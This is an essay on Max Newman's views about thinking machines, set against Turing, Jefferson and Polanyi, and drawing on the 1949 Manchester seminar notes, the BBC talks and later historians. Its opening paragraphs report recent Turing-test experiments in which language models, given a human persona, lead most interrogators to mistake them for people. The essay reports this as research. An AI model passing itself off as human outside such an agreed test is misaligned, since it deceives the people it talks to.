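Machines have now passed several versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's 1950 arrangement, with interrogators questioning a human and a machine side by side for five minutes. The interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when its instructions gave it a human persona. Without the persona, the figure was 36 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, came closer to Newman's "no questions barred". Their participants could ask ChatGPT 5.2 anything, in Finnish, with no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. In their final judgments, 17 people were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

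*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. With no time limit, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. The paper, which Proudfoot co-wrote, quotes Turing's "at least 100 years" in support of caution. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than ChatGPT 5.2 and was instructed to answer in formal language. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, so the formality may well have given the machine away.

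Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and 16 of 37 interrogators, or 43 per cent, were right. That result is a benchmark for machines on Copeland's reading of Turing's 1952 forecast, which is that a machine will have to deceive people as often as the man does. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute games, and Temtsin and colleagues report that interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 in 41 per cent of them. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, "at least 100 years" was too long an estimate, and Newman and Turing were both too cautious.

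Machines have also solved mathematical problems for which no method was known. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that one of the company's models found the argument. If Newman had asked only for results, machines would have met his condition.

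He also asked that they find their results "in the way that men do", which is harder to judge. Some evidence favours the machines. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), writes that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Success on roughly one in eleven looks more like Newman's "appreciable chance" than random trial. But a model may try and reject many ideas in response to one prompt, and a count of solved problems does not show how it chose among them. To apply Newman's test, people would have to go behind the scenes, which he had said Turing's rules forbid.

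### Did Turing and Newman turn Jefferson's objections aside?

Copeland's introduction says that the passages in which Turing explains his test are the most important for Turing scholarship, a reasonable judgment in a book of Turing's writings. Copeland also credits Newman with the chess routine and the test named after him. But he does not mention Newman's remarks on the concept of number, the mosaic or the thousands of millions of years, so a reader who stops at the introduction misses both Newman's best defence of the machines and his main doubts about them.

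Copeland also says that Turing and Newman "for the most part" easily turn aside Jefferson's "numerous pot shots" at the idea of a thinking machine. Newman does answer Jefferson easily on learning, but he has more trouble when Jefferson doubts that a machine could ever refuse a program because it did not like it. Newman says he could make the machine print a refusal, but admits that this would be a "rather childish trick" and not what Jefferson wanted to know. He adds that "it's hard to pin down what you want". Jefferson then explains that he wants the machine to reject the problem because "it offends it in some way", and nobody addresses this.

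Newman also does not answer Jefferson's claim that emotion makes human thought quite different from a machine's. Braithwaite half agrees with Jefferson and suggests that a machine may need appetites and some "emotional apparatus" to learn from experience. Turing expects emotional displays to appear as a by-product of teaching. When Jefferson warns against making this sound easy, Newman agrees that they are getting rather far from existing machines.

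Copeland's pairing of Turing and Newman against Jefferson is therefore too simple. Newman questioned Turing about concepts and time more precisely than Jefferson did, and Turing's answers left much of the difficulty unresolved. Jefferson eventually allowed that the result of a machine's work "has to be conceded as thought", though he still believed that man "is the one with the ideas". He also took up Newman's phrase about the "pounce on an idea" and said that physiologists were particularly ignorant of how it happens. Newman and Jefferson both thought that existing machines lacked ideas of their own, but only Newman said what a machine would have to do to change people's minds.

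## Other records of Newman's views, and what biographers and historians make of them

More than two years before the broadcast, Newman asked whether a machine could have an original idea. He did so at the 1949 seminar, which Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's professor of philosophy, organised to discuss Turing's claims about computers. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who held a chair of social studies, opened the seminar with a paper. He used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published in 1931 to argue that people can solve problems that machines cannot.

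### Gödel's sentences and Gödel's paper

In a formal system, every proof starts from fixed axioms and follows fixed rules, so a machine could check it. For any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself, so it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, but a machine that works only within the system can never prove it. Polanyi concluded that the mind is not a machine.

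Newman's answer appears in the seminar notes, which Copeland published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine* and credited to "Alan Turing and others". Newman said that Gödel's sentences come from "a definite rule", so a machine can produce them too. Given the axioms and rules of a system, the machine writes out the unprovable sentence and adds it as a new axiom. The enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, which the machine constructs in the same way, and so on.

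This does not fully answer Polanyi's argument. A single program can make all these additions, but everything it can then prove belongs to one larger system, which has its own unprovable sentence that is not among the additions. If the programmer tells the machine to add that sentence too, the resulting system will have another. But people may not do any better. Gödel's sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and perhaps nobody can tell whether a system as complicated as a brain or a very large program is consistent. So Newman had good grounds for saying that the mind–machine problem "cannot be solved logically".

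Newman then said the interesting question was whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper, which seemed to require "an original set of syntheses". Once somebody has Gödel's rule, producing the sentences is routine, but Gödel had to think of the rule. Newman made much the same distinction on the radio in 1952, when he asked how a machine could invent the concept of number.

In the notes, Newman says that the problem "must rest on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new", and that this is "to be worked on experimentally". It is unclear whose belief he meant. He may have been a sceptic who held it himself and wanted to see it tested, or he may have been telling Polanyi that the case against machines rested on an unproved belief. Gonçalves reads the passage as evidence that Newman, like Turing, thought only experience could decide the question. He adds that Newman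 turned Polanyi's argument from Gödel into a form of Lovelace's dictum, since both now depended on whether a machine could do anything new. This is a fair reading, but Newman and Turing could have agreed that the question was empirical and still expected different answers.

### How far to trust the notes

Hodges's *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949* reproduces the five-page typescript. Hodges and Copeland both obtained it from Wolfe Mays, who attended the seminar as a young philosophy lecturer. Its heading includes the words "rough draft", and nobody has named the note-taker. It contains only five remarks from before the break, so most of the opening session is missing. Question marks replace some speakers' names. One remark, about neural networks, is attributed to "Neumann", who may be Newman.

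Polanyi also remembered the discussion differently, and in a book published nine years later he credited Turing, not Newman, with showing the meeting that a machine could go on constructing Gödel's sentences and asserting them as axioms. Both men may have made the point, which follows from work Turing had published before the war and that Newman knew. The notes are therefore good evidence that Newman used the argument, but not that he thought of it or put it in these words.

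After the break the talk turned to the brain, and the notes record several more remarks by Newman. J. Z. Young, a zoologist who studied the nervous system, complained that physiologists did not know what to measure. Newman suggested considering how somebody might work out the design of a calculating machine from the outside, and then trying the same methods on the brain. Young described octopuses that normally remembered a simple trick for eight to ten days. After he cut out one group of cells, they remembered it for only five or six minutes. Newman asked whether this supported a theory of "electrical-charge stores", like those in the Manchester machine.

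He also recommended starting, as the atomists had, with a "billiard ball" hypothesis that was obviously wrong but gave people somewhere to begin. Young and Jefferson agreed. But Newman warned that a model is not an explanation, and that a model-maker assumes some quantitative solution is possible and leaves the rest out. He was thus willing to use the computer as a model of the brain without claiming that the brain was a computer.

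The argument continued after the seminar. In *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, Swinton prints a note to the American neurologist Warren McCulloch from Newman's neighbour J. Yule Bogue, who worked in the drugs industry. Bogue describes an "amusing evening discussion", probably in December 1949, with Turing, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson, Young and the engineer Williams. He jokes that a computer might have sorted out the arguments, but does not report what they were. So Newman had argued with Jefferson about minds and machines at least twice before the broadcast.

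### The railway points and Lovelace's dictum

Newman's talk of 8 May 1951 is better recorded, because a BBC typist transcribed it from the disc. Jones summarised it in 2004, with long quotations. Most of the talk explains why computers are powerful although each operation is simple. Newman's main point was that they can do "a big job from a few instructions", because they can repeat them. If a machine needed 100,000 instructions to do 100,000 sums, he said, somebody would have to punch them all on a tape, and might as well do the sums with pencil and paper. Jones objects that the same tape could be used again with other data, but this doesn't affect Newman's main point.

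To stop the repetition, the machine needs a conditional instruction. In Newman's example, the machine goes on to the next instruction if line 27 of the store is empty, and otherwise jumps back to instruction 12. If this test is instruction 20, line 27 starts at 1,000, and one of the repeated instructions before the test subtracts 1 from line 27, the machine will go through instructions 12 to 20 a thousand times. Nine instructions then produce 9,000 operations. Newman thought that arrangements of this kind produced the complicated behaviour that gave "some colour" to comparisons with mental processes.

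Newman did not want listeners to imagine the machine reading line 27 and making up its mind. He said it "obeys" its instructions in exactly the sense that a train "obeys" the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. He was objecting to the jargon of obeying and choosing, which makes a simple operation sound like a decision. Taken alone, the remark sounds like Jefferson, but Newman did not say that nothing built from such operations could think, and he rejected that inference eight months later in his comparison with the mosaics at Ravenna.

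Jones also notes that the comparison with a train is misleading in one respect. Anyone who knows how the points are set can tell where the train will go, but a programmer often cannot tell what a program will do. For example, one simple rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 26 leads to 1 in ten steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. Although the rule fixes every step, hardly anyone could guess these results without working them out.

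Newman made this point himself at the end of the talk. He said it was not difficult to write a program so complex that its author could not predict the course of the calculation, and it was not obvious that anyone could "discover a routine" to obtain the same results. He concluded that Lovelace's dictum "needs to be received with some reserve". According to the dictum, a machine can do only what its programmers *know how* to order it to do. But if a machine obtains a result that its programmers could not have set out to obtain, they have in a sense ordered something they did not know how to order.

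Three days earlier Hartree had told listeners that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly" and that Lovelace's words still applied. A week after Newman, Turing said that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but that we need not know what the consequences will be. Jones sums up the three talks by saying that Hartree accepted Lovelace's dictum, Newman had reservations about it and Turing rejected it. This ranks their conclusions accurately, but Newman's argument is much closer to Turing's than the ranking suggests. Turing went further mainly in saying that a machine has "originated something" when its program does something interesting that nobody had anticipated.

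Newman may have stopped short because he was unsure, or because of the order of the talks. He said that the end of his talk was "not the place" for such "fascinating but controversial topics". Hartree had already announced that Turing would deal with games and thinking, so Newman probably knew this and may have left the subject to Turing. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland, like Sara Turing, mistakenly calls Turing's talk the second of the series. Newman spoke before Turing, so he was the first of the two to question the dictum on the radio.

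Turing began his own talk by quoting an unnamed mathematician who had told him, about computers, that "you and I know that they are" brains. This could have been Newman, but none of Newman's recorded remarks is nearly as blunt.

In his 2016 article, Jones takes a different view of Newman, grouping him with Hartree and the physicist MacKay as physical scientists who saw computers as "essentially calculating machines" and talk of their thinking as "fanciful and misleading". He says they argued from the simple operations inside the machine, and he treats Turing as the exception among them. The comparison with a train fits this description, but Newman's doubts about the dictum do not. The article quotes nothing new from Newman and mentions the 1952 discussion only in a note. Jones's earlier account, which quotes the talk at length, is more reliable.

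### Turing in *The Times*

The dispute with Jefferson had become public in June 1949. On 10 June *The Times* reported Jefferson's lecture to the surgeons, in which he said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A reporter asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply, and Turing said he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The *British Medical Journal* commented that Turing was probably not entirely serious.

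In the same interview, Turing made his announcement about machines thinking for themselves. Hodges comments in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that this was "in no way the official purpose" of the laboratory and "at variance with anything Newman or Williams would have said".

It is unclear whether Newman replied in print. Jones lists another item headed "The Mechanical Brain" in *The Times* of 16 June, but gives no author. A letter from Newman that week would be valuable evidence, because he would have had to decide whether to support what Turing had just said in the laboratory's name.

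Hodges is probably right about the official purpose, given Newman's plans for the machine. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* adds that Newman emphasized pure mathematics partly for tactical reasons. The government was already paying for the computer Turing had designed at the National Physical Laboratory, where most of the expected work was in applied mathematics, so a second machine needed a different justification.

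We can infer little from the official purpose about Newman's own beliefs, which are what Gonçalves's reading of the seminar concerns. Hodges and Gonçalves can both be right, because Newman could have regarded machine thought as a question for experiment without regarding it as the laboratory's job. They would disagree only if Hodges meant that Newman rejected the idea of machine thought itself. His phrase "anything Newman … would have said" is loose enough to mean this, but he cites no statement by Newman that supports it. Four months after Turing's interview, Newman told the seminar that the question should be "worked on experimentally". Hodges also names Newman among the people whose discussions stimulated Turing's 1950 paper.

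### "Mild support" and the memoir of 1955

Sara Turing gave the earliest judgment of the 1952 discussion. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, she writes that her son "vigorously maintained" that the machines could be said to think, "with some mild support from Professor Newman", and that he "bore the brunt" of the objections, particularly Jefferson's. "Mild" could mean that Newman only partly agreed with Turing, or that he agreed but argued less forcefully. She had a copy of the script, so she was not relying only on memory. But she simplified her son's position, since on the radio he had declined to define thinking and talked of "Grade A" machines. She seems to have divided the speakers into two sides and put Newman on Alan's, which fits Newman's exchanges with Jefferson better than his questions to Turing about new concepts.

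In his Royal Society memoir, *Alan Mathison Turing 1912-1954*, Newman presented most of Turing's work as a single inquiry into how far mechanical explanations of nature can go. He also recalled, with evident enjoyment, the arguments about brains and machines in the late 1940s. He wrote that when people assumed an unbridgeable gap between the two, Turing liked to challenge them to set an examination paper that a man could pass and a machine could not. This challenge is close to the Turing test. But the memoir was about Turing, and Newman did not use it to say whether he thought such a paper could exist.

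Hodges criticizes Newman's memoir of Turing in his essay *Alan Turing — a Cambridge Scientific Mind* (2002). He thinks Newman was "apparently embarrassed" by Turing's work on computing, which a pure mathematician would regard as trivial. Newman gave far more space to Turing's pre-war work on logic, and regretted that the war had taken Turing away from serious problems. He also wrote that the designers of the new computers had not known of the universal machine, apparently forgetting that Turing was one of them. Hodges believes this did lasting damage to Turing's reputation.

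Hodges also wonders whether Newman had the Turing test in mind when he used the word "gimcrack", meaning showy but flimsy. This is unlikely, because Newman used it to describe Turing's everyday life and his bicycle. The rest of the criticism concerns how Newman ranked different kinds of mathematics. He could consider programming trivial as mathematics and still believe that a programmed machine might one day think. But the memoir suggests that he did not consider machine intelligence the most important part of Turing's work.

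### Why Newman left the research to Turing

The most recent of these judgments is in Swinton's *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve* (2024), a post he revised until December 2025. He says that Turing in 1950 wanted to use computers "to do thinking" through mathematical logic. He argues that the same hope had persuaded Newman to move to Manchester, against the wishes of his wife Lyn, and later to recruit Turing. But Newman "never did any active research on the computer", which left Turing "intellectually, entirely on his own". The engineers took control, and the mathematicians spent their time on numerical calculation instead. Audrey Bates, one of two young mathematicians who shared Turing's office, began by programming a system of logic called the lambda calculus, but soon moved to more routine programming.

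Swinton makes Newman's aim sound closer to Turing's than the documents show. Newman wrote to von Neumann in 1946 that he planned to use the machine for algebra and topology, and mathematical logic was at most one of several subjects he had in mind. "Never" is also a little too strong. According to the University of Manchester's history, Newman and Turing began working in the summer of 1948 towards the 1949 search for Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two, such as 31. But the search was a long calculation by a known method, and it could not have shown whether a machine could think of anything new.

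Swinton also prints part of a letter to Turing from Beatrice Worsley, a Canadian doctoral student at Cambridge who spent some months at Manchester from the autumn of 1950. She was still trying to think of a property of the human mind that the imitation game could not duplicate, and felt that if there was one, it must lie "in the direction of spontaneity". Swinton calls such an engaged response "rather unusual among mathematicians of the time". Newman's remarks about the "sudden pounce on an idea" show a similar interest, so Turing was not quite as isolated as Swinton suggests. But although Newman had told the seminar that the problem called for experiments, and his university had a computer, there is no sign that he ever tried any experiments himself.
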